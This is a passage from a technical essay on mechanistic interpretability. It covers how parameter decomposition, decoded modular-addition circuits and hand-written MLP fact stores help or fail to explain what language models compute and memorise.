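The basketball memory shows why the adversary is needed. In the answer about Jordan, the parts for LeBron James and Phelps cancel each other. Removing both leaves the right output, 1, so a test that removes them together would count both as unnecessary. But removing only Phelps's part lowers the output to 1/2, and removing only James's raises it to 3/2. The adversary would find these cases, so both parts would count as important for this answer.

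Bushnaq and colleagues describe a way to cheat a test that only removes all the unused parts together. Someone could invent one part for each training input, choosing it to produce the right output when every other part is off. These parts would reproduce every answer without using anything inside the original network, so they would list the network's content without describing its mechanism. The adversary exposes this by leaving some of the supposedly unused parts on, where they interfere with the answer.

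This strictness could become a problem when facts share weights. In the basketball memory, every part affects every answer, so the method could not call any part unused. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that a sufficiently thorough adversary can exploit interference from parts most people would regard as inactive. They have not settled how much of this interference a good decomposition should withstand.

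### How much the parts explain

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition covers the 24 weight matrices inside the layers, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed, 9,972 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of these per token.

The table shows how well the model predicts text when it uses only some of this material. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

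| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Removable parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Keeping only the parts that the method identifies as important therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. The small rise in loss might understate the effect on rare facts, because the loss is an average over all text and a model could forget many obscure athletes without changing it much. The count of live parts also leaves out any part whose average importance is below one in a million, so it would miss a part that mattered only for one athlete whose name came up less than once in a million tokens.

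The decomposition also failed under an adversarial search for combinations of supposedly unused parts whose removal changes the model's predictions. After 20 steps, the search had changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change. After 160 steps, the KL divergence was 25, so removing some sets of these parts completely changes the output.

### Editing one part by hand

Someone who has read a part correctly should be able to predict what editing it will do. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. They found six parts in the MLP of layer 2 (counting from zero) that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the writing direction of one of these parts with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like `:o`.

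Unlike in ROME, where an optimiser finds the new value, people chose the new direction themselves because they understood what the part did.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with adapters, which are small trained additions to a weight matrix. They trained the adapters to produce the same "o" while changing nearby predictions as little as possible. Adapters trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, but larger ones across text in general. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit on both measures.

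The researchers call this a very preliminary test, and acknowledge that they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted only to emoticons. The test still shows that they understood one part well enough to change the model's behaviour deliberately. But the model only has to recognise the start of an emoticon, so the edit doesn't involve looking up a stored fact about a particular person.

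*Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition* (2026) describes a more successful edit to the same model, intended to destroy its ability to predict German without harming its English. Training a single number, the strength of one part that responds to German, reduced the model's German to chance level with little damage to its English. This took about four tokens of German text, compared with 32 for the adapters. French and Spanish also remained almost intact, although the experimenter had forgotten to specify that. The model's Italian got worse, apparently because the part didn't respond only to German.

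An earlier attempt used 16 parts, most of them related to foreign languages in general. It worked better than adapters when there was little German text, but worse when there was more. The author then read the labels and kept only the part whose label mentioned German alone. The comparison favouring four tokens is a little unfair, since the decomposition had already used plenty of German. Because the method only strengthens, weakens or reverses existing parts, it cannot teach the model anything new.

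### Attribution graphs and working reconstructions

To study how individual parts produce an answer together, Bushnaq and colleagues drew *attribution graphs*, which show how strongly each active part influenced the others and the output on a particular prompt. For one prompt, which opened an angle bracket and listed the letters u and v, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The main direct contributors in the graph were two MLP parts. Removing both from the model lowered the probability to 0.046.

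How complete such a graph looks depends on the test. A graph of 14 parts gave the right prediction for this prompt when everything outside it was removed, but failed completely against the adversary. A graph for a slightly shorter prompt, chosen using the adversary, had 162 parts.

Even with the larger attribution graphs, nobody can get the model's output without also running the original model, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge. The graph records how much one part of the model influenced another, but not the function that connects them. For Sanderson and Sun's neuron, an attribution graph for "Michael Jordan" would have arrows from both names to the neuron, and another from the neuron to "basketball". It would not show that the neuron adds up the matches, subtracts 1 and turns any negative result into zero. Without that rule, a reader can't tell whether "Michael" alone would switch the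 neuron on, and so can't work out what the model would answer for Michael Phelps.

A *working reconstruction* would include the rule. Someone could use it to calculate the network's answer for a new name, right or wrong, without running the network. Such rules would come from how the parts combine at the neurons, which Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study. They report early signs that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but call the evidence far from definitive.

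Another way to get a model that runs is to replace the MLPs with more interpretable components trained to imitate them. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) draws its attribution graphs through such a replacement model, which can produce outputs but may reach them differently from the original. VPD avoids this problem because its parts come from the original weights, but the interactions between those parts still have to be explained.

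### What these methods would have to show on facts

The closest test on stored facts is *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), which applied an earlier version of parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small using only two sentences. One said that Kobe Bryant plays basketball, and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The decomposition found 96 active parts. In the first MLP, two parts were active only for tokens in Bryant's name, and one only for "Woods". Suppressing the directions of an athlete's parts made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other athlete. After the edit for Woods, the model could still name him as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit damaged only the route from athlete to sport.

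Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stored the facts, but the evidence fits another explanation equally well. The parts may only help to recognise Bryant or Woods, like an entity neuron, and later layers may supply the sport. Both sentences were about an athlete's sport, so they can't distinguish a part that stores "basketball" from one that identifies Bryant. Using only two sentences also put little pressure on the method to separate the parts for these facts from the parts for thousands of others.

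*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) addresses the difficulty of working with larger models by tying each rank-one part to a feature in the activations. An encoder identifies which features are present in the activations at each token, and each of those features switches on one part. Together, the parts that are on must reproduce the output of the weight matrix they came from. VPD instead evaluates its parts by the output of the whole model, which gives less direct guidance in a deep network.

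Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on one matrix from each of three pretrained models. In one test, they gave a language model four text examples that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In another test, they removed the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how concentrated the change was on that feature, compared with removing the same number of random parts.

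| Model | Odd one out: Cao and colleagues | Odd one out: VPD | Targeting against random: Cao and colleagues | Targeting against random: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 3.1 times | 0.9 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 2.7 times | 0.5 times |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 6.7 times | 0.9 times |

The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* had described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for models that people care about. In these results, VPD did no better than guessing or random removal on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, on single matrices, so people with more experience of VPD might get better results. Their own edits were also far from precise. On Qwen, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% as large as the change in the others.

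They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small and traced some information through one MLP. One part reads features for NBC, ABC and Fox, and a second writes features for news in general. This resembles a rule more than a stored fact, because it maps several specific names to something they have in common.

For facts about individuals, the encoder could hide the most important step. Suppose it switches on one part only for Michael Jordan. Then the encoder, which isn't in the original network, has combined his two names, and that step is what Google DeepMind wanted to explain. Cao and colleagues would have to show how the network's own weights combine the names. This is less of a problem for VPD, because its importance estimates only identify which parts matter, and the model still runs when all the parts are left on.

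Both methods would also have to separate facts that a model looks up together. Pythia retrieves an athlete's sport from the name alone, whatever the prompt is about, and it may retrieve his team and shirt number at the same time. An encoder that sees only the activations at Jordan's name could then switch on a single part that writes all three facts, and a reader would still have to work out which portion of that part's writing direction stands for basketball. VPD might do better if the later text needs only one of the facts, but one of its developers said in comments on the announcement that it would struggle with circuits that are always active together.

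The 1,500 athletes would make a good test. Someone could decompose Pythia's weights, pick out the parts for Jordan's sport, and change them so that the model answers "baseball" while its answers about his team, his number and the other athletes' sports stay the same. The edit should still work when an adversary removes supposedly unused parts. A harder test would be to calculate the sports of new athletes from the parts and the rules for combining them, without running Pythia, and check the results against Pythia's answers, including the wrong ones. Neither VPD nor the method of Cao and colleagues has yet passed such a test on stored facts.

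## Why a decoded rule can be rebuilt and a list of facts only copied

Researchers have decoded networks that calculate their answers much more successfully than networks that store them. In several cases, they have understood a network's method well enough to build a new network, or write an ordinary program, that does the same job.

### Adding on a circle

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which numbers return to zero when they reach a limit, as hours do on a clock. If the limit is 113, then 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly,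 a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

By then the network was adding angles. Its method has four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle, like a position on a dial with 113 marks. For the number $a$, the angle is $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents it by its cosine and sine. It does this for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which act like five dials turning at different speeds.
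2. Attention and the MLP multiply these cosines and sines to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle. If the two angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for example, the cosine of their sum is $\cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$.
3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights turn each dial back by $c$, which gives $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other.
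4. The network adds up the results from the five dials to get the score for $c$.

A single dial would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For 50 + 80, the right answer would score 1 and two wrong answers would score 0.998. With five dials counted equally, 17 scores 5, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 33, score about 2.6. (The trained network weights the five dials somewhat unequally.)

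When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. Their description of the network, a weighted sum of the five cosines, also performed slightly better than the network itself. Replacing the network's scores with this sum reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote the weights for this task as a formula. The network has one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. For the inputs $n$ and $m$, a possible answer $q$ and the limit $p$, the weights of unit $k$ are

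$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}n+\varphi_k\right),\quad \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}m+\psi_k\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}q+\varphi_k+\psi_k\right)$$

where $\varphi_k$ and $\psi_k$ are random angles. The first two are input weights and the third is an output weight. Squaring the sum of two cosines produces their product, which contains the cosine of the combined angle. It also produces several unwanted waves, but their random angles differ from unit to unit, so in a wide network they mostly cancel. Anyone can choose a new limit, calculate the weights and have a working network without training it.

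It is hard to tell how much examining a trained network contributed to this formula. Gromov cites an earlier blog post on reverse-engineering the algorithm, but the trigonometry is old, and the task itself may determine the formula. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues that if a network of this type is wide enough and has the largest possible margin, every unit must follow Gromov's pattern at a single frequency. So someone could in principle have derived the formula without examining a trained network.

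The details depend on the network's design. For networks with ReLU units, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that hand-built versions were more accurate when their input weights followed square waves instead of smooth cosines. The square waves were also closer to what its trained networks had learned. Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same addition table could learn entirely different circuits, although *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the circuits only seem different. Someone building a network doesn't have to resolve this disagreement, because any variant that adds correctly will work.

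Large language models also have general methods of addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who report that Llama 3.1 8B uses a single base-10 mechanism to add months, weekdays and hours.

### Curves, carried digits and a video game

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier rebuilding, of ten neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Simple edge filters feed into detectors for lines and slight curves, which feed into the curve detectors. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, wrote weights for an artificial version on the same principles, without looking at the original's weights. Its neurons responded to synthetic curves much as the originals did, across a range of radii and orientations.

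The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but many of them repeat one pattern at different angles. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount to explain about fiftyfold. The geometric rule was enough to build a curve detector by hand, but Shah notes that the handmade version, unlike the trained one, was not robust to colours and textures.

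In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers called the hidden state. Their method, MIPS, trains the smallest network it can find for a task, simplifies its weights, and checks whether the hidden states fall into a few tight clusters or onto a regular grid. If they do, MIPS labels them with bits or whole numbers and tabulates how the labels change at each step. It then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes the result as a Python program.

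When the network added binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carried digit. MIPS wrote a program that carries a 1 whenever at least two of the three incoming digits are 1, which is the standard method. Michaud and colleagues proved that the program works for all binary numbers, not just those in the test set.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Some of MIPS's failures came from noise, which put a few wrong numbers into the table. Others came from networks that used continuous quantities, for instance to track which digit was in the majority. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, and most had a short known algorithm, so MIPS found the rule only about half the time even when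 there was one to find.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of work to small transformers. They translate a transformer into RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. The translation is exact under a technical assumption about how the model rescales its vectors, but it explains very little by itself because the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore remove as much of the program as they can while it still agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs.

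For models that also worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on, this often left a short, readable program, such as one that counts brackets. It did not work for models that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that those models rely on more entangled mechanisms, which are less like programs.

Language models can now turn a program into network weights. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small game-playing networks in a single reply, with no tools. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for the video game Breakout in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They then had Astra and another model, Claude Opus 5.5, each translate one of Astra's networks into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra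 had put a simple plan into the weights: predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there.

Nobody, however, has a short program for recognising handwritten digits. Astra's networks got 50% of the test images right on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%, and training a network of the same design gets 97%. The shapes of digits are far from arbitrary, so a task can have plenty of regularity and still be hard to write down as a short program. Lillicrap and Kording made much the same point about what people know about balloons.

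### The bigger table is easier to rebuild

In the successful cases, a short description generates many answers. The rule "add, then take the remainder after dividing by 113" generates all 12,769 entries in the addition table for 113. Each entry could be any of 113 numbers, so listing them separately takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits per entry, or about 87,000 bits in all.

The table of sports for the 1,500 athletes in Google DeepMind's study is much smaller. If the three sports are equally likely and names give no clue to them, listing the sports in an agreed order of names takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits per athlete, or about 2,400 bits.

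| | Addition modulo 113 | Sports of 1,500 athletes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the full list | About 87,000 bits | About 2,400 bits |
| Shortest description | One line | Almost always about 2,400 bits |
| What 30% of the entries reveal about the rest | All of it, to someone who finds the rule | How common each sport is |

The "almost always" follows from counting. There are $3^{1500}$ ways to assign the sports, and each needs its own description. There are so few short bit strings that fewer than one assignment in $2^{100}$ has a description even 100 bits shorter than the list. Gromov similarly notes that most possible tables of numbers contain random entries, and that no amount of training on one part of such a table will help a network predict the rest.

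Hand-built networks show how much smaller a rule can be than a list of its answers. There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and *TinyAdder*, a transformer with handwritten weights, adds any of them correctly using 36 parameters. That count is low partly because it treats repeated values as one parameter and leaves out simple copying. Zarechnev (2026), in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*, reached perfect ten-digit addition with a trained transformer of 57 parameters.

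Someone who has decoded how a network does modular addition can build a new network that follows the same rule and solves problems the original was never given. Rebuilding a network's knowledge of which sports 1,500 athletes play requires copying all 1,500 answers, because no rule produces them, and the copied answers don't help identify the sport of any other athlete.

### What the argument rules out

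In the fourth post on its study, the Google DeepMind team distinguishes *microfeatures*, which are specific to one example, such as being Michael Jordan, from *macrofeatures*, which many examples share, such as having the first name George. In a task of pure memorisation, no available macrofeature helps to predict the answer, because if one did, the network could partly generalise. A neuron in the middle of the network can therefore represent only something irrelevant or an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures, such as a sum that gives LeBron James a weight of 3 and the baseball player Aaron Judge a weight of 1.

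Such a neuron is a small lookup table, and the network's output is a sum of these tables. The team concludes that a network that has purely memorised its facts has no meaningful intermediate steps to find. Researchers can write out the whole table but cannot break the lookup into simpler operations that make sense separately.

Real facts are seldom purely arbitrary, as the same post acknowledges. Most English nouns add an "s" in the plural, so a learner has to memorise only exceptions such as "children". The last part of an athlete's name predicts their sport better than guessing. The post calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb".

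Rules of thumb may save less than one would expect, though. Suppose each name raised the chance of one sport to 60% and left 20% for each of the others. The list would still take about 2,060 bits instead of 2,400. By contrast, suppose someone corrupted 128 entries of the addition table, about 1% of it. The positions and values of the wrong entries take about 1,900 bits to record, so the rule still saves nearly all the bits needed to list the table. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) studies networks trained on partly corrupted tables. These networks can learn the rule and memorise the wrong entries at the same time. Someone decoding such a network could rebuild the rule but would have to copy the wrong entries.

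Facts can also predict each other. For example, if you know that an athlete plays for the Chicago Bulls, you can infer the sport. If a model stores the team and derives the sport from it, it is using a rule, like the line in the Prolog program that makes every player an athlete. Pure memorisation therefore describes the three-sport list on its own better than it describes everything a language model stores about the athletes.

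A more serious weakness is that the argument doesn't show that the method of storing an arbitrary list has to be obscure. It shows only that nobody can shorten the list. Prolog stores arbitrary facts and retrieves them by steps anyone can follow. So does a linear associative memory, in which each part compares the input with one person's key and adds that person's answer in proportion to the match. These steps concern individual people, so in Google DeepMind's terms they involve only microfeatures. They are still meaningful, and the same one-line description of the method applies even to 1,500 sports chosen by rolling dice.

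The Google DeepMind team partly allows for this. It suggests looking for structure in how the lookup is organised, even if no neuron has a general meaning. For example, each neuron might be a weak predictor, and the network might add up their predictions. But the team had already found that whenever it disproved one hypothesis of this kind, several similar ones remained, and it saw no efficient way to search through them.

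The difficulty with Pythia may therefore come less from the arbitrariness of its facts than from how training arranged them. Training rewards correct answers but not readable arrangements, as Ramsey and colleagues' network of animal facts showed on a small scale. A way of storing facts is a rule, so someone could understand and rebuild it without being able to predict a single athlete's sport. They would still have to supply the list of facts, as they would with Garcia and colleagues' formula for writing facts into an MLP.

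### Using a decoded mechanism in a new design

Knowing a mechanism can also help someone design a different kind of network. The clearest example involves *induction heads*, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues argued that this ability accounts for most of what transformers can learn from their input text.

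Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) used this finding to investigate why state space models predicted text less well than transformers. A state space model keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing every token with every other, so it needs less computation on long texts. They gave small models two tests. In the induction head test, the model must recall what followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads a series such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and should answer "2".

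The existing state space models did poorly on both tests. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the ability to remember a token after a particular event or to compare tokens across the text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part of the layer stores the last few tokens, and another can store information for the rest of the text. The layer multiplies signals together to gate what enters and leaves this long-term store. When the previous token was "a", one gate lets the "2" in, and when "a" appears again, a second gate lets it out.

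The table gives accuracy on the two tests for two-layer models, and perplexity on ordinary web text for models of about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
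| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap, which is good evidence that the diagnosis was right. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers did better than the transformer, at 19.6. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so H3's design added little once a model had some attention layers.

Fu and colleagues mainly took two tests for an ability from the work on transformers. They based the H3 layer loosely on an existing simplified form of attention and copied no weights, so H3 had to learn its facts from 50 billion tokens of text, like the models it was compared with. But it can recall that "a" goes with "2" because the pair is in the text it is reading, and the same mechanism works for any other pair.

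Later designers built on the diagnosis. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these models, credits H3 with closing most of the gap before the introduction of *selectivity*. Selectivity lets newer models such as Mamba update their memory differently for different tokens. *Zoology* (2023) also focused on recall to measure and improve efficient language models.

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) makes more direct use of a decoded mechanism. Trained networks do modular addition on a circle, so the paper gives new networks less freedom to do anything else. One version limits the geometry of the network's vectors, and another makes the network ignore the order of the two numbers it adds. The restrictions were meant to skip the long memorising stage, and they did speed up learning. They help because modular addition requires no memorising, whereas a network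 without the freedom to memorise could not learn 1,500 arbitrary pairings of athletes and sports.

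## Writing a fact store by hand

With one neuron like Sanderson and Sun's for each person, anyone could write a small fact store by hand. It would be almost as easy to read and edit as a Prolog program. Calculating the weights of an MLP is harder when all the facts share them, but people can do it with a formula. The resulting MLP is larger than one that learns the same facts by training.

### From a matrix to an MLP

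The formula starts from the linear associative memory. When keys and values are both vectors of $d$ numbers, this memory is a matrix with $d^2$ weights. If all the keys are at right angles to each other, it can hold at most $d$ facts. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that if the keys and values point in random directions, the number of facts it can hold grows almost in proportion to $d^2$.

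This works because the output only has to match the right answer better than it matches any other answer on a fixed list. Cross-talk can distort the output for Jordan a good deal as long as "basketball" still scores highest. The proof also requires each key to have its own value. If many athletes share the answer "basketball", all their cross-talk affects the same answer, and the capacity may fall back to about $d$.

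The formula gives this matrix's weights without training, but Nichani and colleagues point out that a single step of gradient descent on a simple training objective produces the same weights.

They also gave a formula for an MLP whose capacity grows almost in proportion to its weights. However, the number of facts per weight that they prove it can store is below the theoretical optimum by a factor of about $(\log F)^{11}$, where $F$ is the number of facts. For a thousand facts, that factor is over a billion. The MLP does much better in practice than the proof guarantees, but it still needs many more weights than a trained one.

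In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) split fact storage into two steps. A small MLP turns each key into a short code, and a linear layer expands the code into an output that picks out the right value. This took between 5 and 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier formula.

They also noticed that the best output for a fact is not always its value. Suppose the vector for tennis is (1, 0) and the vector for golf is (2, 0). An MLP that outputs (1, 0) for a tennis player gives tennis a score of 1 and golf a score of 2, so the model answers "golf". If it outputs (−1, 0), the scores are −1 and −2, and the model answers "tennis". Whoever writes the store therefore has to know the vectors of all possible wrong answers as well as the right one.

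### The recipe

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a simpler formula with a stronger guarantee. (A Hebbian memory, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens the connections between things that occur together, as the linear associative memory does.) Their MLP has the form

$$\text{MLP}(x) = B\,(Ax \odot Gx)$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $A$ and $G$ are matrices with one row for each of $m$ neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron takes the dot product of the input with its row of $A$ and with its row of $G$, then multiplies the two results. The MLPs in many current language models have a similar design, except that they pass one of the two dot products through a nonlinear function before multiplying.

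Writing the facts into this MLP takes three steps:

1. Fill $A$ and $G$ with random numbers. These two matrices contain no facts.
2. Pass each key $k_i$ through them to get the featurised key $\phi(k_i) = Ak_i \odot Gk_i$, which lists the activations of the $m$ neurons for that key.
3. Multiply each fact's value $v_i$ by its featurised key and add up the results, which gives $B = \sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{T}$.

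All the facts end up in $B$, and each one generally changes every entry of it. To recall a fact, the MLP featurises the key in the question and multiplies it by $B$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i v_i\,\big(\phi(k_i)\cdot\phi(x)\big)$$

This is the linear memory again, except that it compares featurised keys instead of the keys themselves. If the random numbers have the right scale, the comparison is approximately the square of the original overlap:

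$$\phi(k)\cdot\phi(x) = \frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}(a_r\cdot k)(a_r\cdot x)(g_r\cdot k)(g_r\cdot x)\;\approx\;(k\cdot x)^2$$

In this sum, $a_r$ and $g_r$ are standard random versions of neuron $r$'s two rows. The first two factors for each neuron are $a_r\cdot k$ and $a_r\cdot x$. If $k$ and $x$ point the same way, these factors always have the same sign, so their product is positive. If $k$ and $x$ are at right angles, the signs agree half the time, and the products cancel on average. In general, the product's average over all random directions is $k\cdot x$. The two factors with $g_r$ have the same average product, and because $a_r$ and $g_r$ are independent, the average product of all four factors is $(k\cdot x)^2$. A single neuron gives a very noisy estimate of this average, but with $m$ neurons together the error shrinks to about $1/\sqrt m$.

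Squaring reduces cross-talk because a key of length 1 overlaps with itself by 1, which stays at 1, while an overlap of 0.1 with another key falls to 0.01. In the basketball example, the three athletes' keys overlap with each other by −1/2, which becomes 1/4 when squared. When an editor changed Phelps's value to +1 in the linear memory, all three outputs became 0. With exact squared overlaps, the same change gives each athlete an output of 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so all three answers are right.

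This takes three weights instead of two, because the squared overlap of two keys in a plane is the dot product of two lists of three numbers ($p^2$, $\sqrt2\,pq$ and $q^2$ for a key with entries $p$ and $q$). Squaring the overlap doesn't remove the cross-talk. If the editor deletes the fact about Phelps instead of changing it, the output for him is 1/2, which counts as a "yes" even though nobody stored one.

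### How many facts fit

Garcia and colleagues judge the store by its margin, the right answer's lead over a wrong one. If the keys and values point in random directions, each of the other facts raises or lowers the margin by about $1/\sqrt{md}$. This is the product of the error in comparing that fact's key with the key in the question, about $1/\sqrt m$, and the overlap between its value and the answers being compared, about $1/\sqrt d$.

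These contributions have random signs, so $F$ of them add up to about $\sqrt F$ times one of them, or $\sqrt{F/(md)}$. But the store has to get every fact right against every wrong answer. The worst of all those comparisons is larger than a typical one by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log F}$. This gives the bound that Garcia and colleagues prove:

$$\gamma_{\min} \;\ge\; 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

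Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest margin of any fact against any wrong answer, $F$ is the number of facts, $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ is the length of the key and value vectors, and $C$ is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself, and the rest is cross-talk. The bound holds with high probability if $m$ is neither very small nor close to $d^2$, and $m$ and $d$ are both at most $F$.

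The guaranteed margin is positive when

$$md > C^2 F\log F$$

Each of the three matrices has $md$ entries, so the MLP has $3md$ weights. The number of weights it needs therefore grows in proportion to $F\log F$.

For example, take vectors of 2,000 numbers and an MLP with 40,000 neurons, which has 240 million weights. The values of $C$ in this table are only illustrations.

| Facts stored | Guaranteed margin if C = 1 | Guaranteed margin if C = 2 |
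|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 million | 0.40 | None |
| 5 million | 0.02 | None |

"None" means the bound is below zero. The store might still work, since the bound covers the worst case. The table also shows that we can learn little about the size of a real store from the formula without measuring it.

The number of weights grows as slowly as it can. With $F$ possible answers, a list of $F$ arbitrary facts takes $F\log_2 F$ bits, so if each weight in an MLP holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must be at least proportional to $F\log F$. The match isn't exact, because the proof assumes weights of unlimited precision. When Garcia and colleagues round the weights, their guarantee needs an extra factor of $\log d$ in the total number of bits.

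Vectors in real models crowd together more than random ones would, which increases cross-talk. Garcia and colleagues extend the bound to any arrangement of vectors by adding factors for how much the keys crowd, how much the values crowd, and whether both kinds of crowding affect the same facts. These factors combine into a penalty, and the number of weights grows with its square, so a penalty of 3 makes the store nine times larger.

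Two changes improve the recipe. *Whitening* rescales the featurised keys so that directions shared by many keys count for less. The data-dependent version, which works best, also fits $A$ and $G$ to the facts instead of leaving them random. It starts from random matrices, calculates the $G$ that best fits the facts, then the $A$ that fits best with the new $G$, and finally a whitened $B$. Each step is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly without gradient descent. This is still a kind of fitting, so "written by hand" describes the plain recipe better.

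Garcia and colleagues searched for the smallest MLP of each kind that stored every fact in a random list. The vectors had 64 to 128 numbers, and the longest lists had 16,384 facts. The data-dependent version needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. MLPs built with Nichani and colleagues' formula needed 10 to 104 times as many as the data-dependent version. When the researchers crowded the vectors together, the data-dependent version needed 4 to 8 times as many parameters as a trained MLP. Its size grows at the same rate as a trained MLP's, but gradient descent evidently finds a more compact arrangement, which the theory does not yet describe.

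### Noisy questions

All these tests give the MLP the exact key. Inside a transformer, the MLP's input comes from attention and rarely matches the key exactly. If attention gives 95% of its weight to "Jordan" and 5% to other words, the MLP receives a vector near Jordan's key, with traces of the other words mixed in. When the right answer leads by a tiny margin, this small error can put a wrong answer ahead.

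Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this with a one-layer transformer. Each prompt contained a key somewhere among meaningless tokens, followed by a token that asked for its value. They first trained the attention layer to find the key and froze it, then inserted trained MLPs of different widths, each storing 2,048 facts. At some intermediate widths, the MLP made no mistakes when tested alone, but the whole transformer still did. The transformer stopped making mistakes only when the margin was well above zero. The error from attention also grew with the number of meaningless tokens.

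A second experiment, on matching books to their authors, shows that the training objective matters too. An MLP trained only to rank the right author first was 100% accurate when tested alone but only about 90% accurate inside the transformer. Garcia and colleagues therefore trained the MLP to reproduce the author's whole vector. An editor who checks every fact in a store, but only outside the transformer, could miss this problem.

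Dugan and colleagues had described a similar tradeoff between how many facts an MLP holds and how well a transformer can use them. This tradeoff may explain why the handmade store compares better with a trained MLP when both are used inside a transformer. Garcia and colleagues report that the data-dependent version then needs at most 3 times as many parameters as a trained MLP for the same number of facts. A trained MLP that only just holds its facts probably has little margin, so it also needs more parameters before a transformer can use it.

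The threefold figure comes from a strict test in which the researchers put a frozen fact store into a one-layer transformer and trained the attention layer around it. They then swapped in a store with a different list of facts and required every answer to be right without further training. An attention layer that had memorised the first list would fail.

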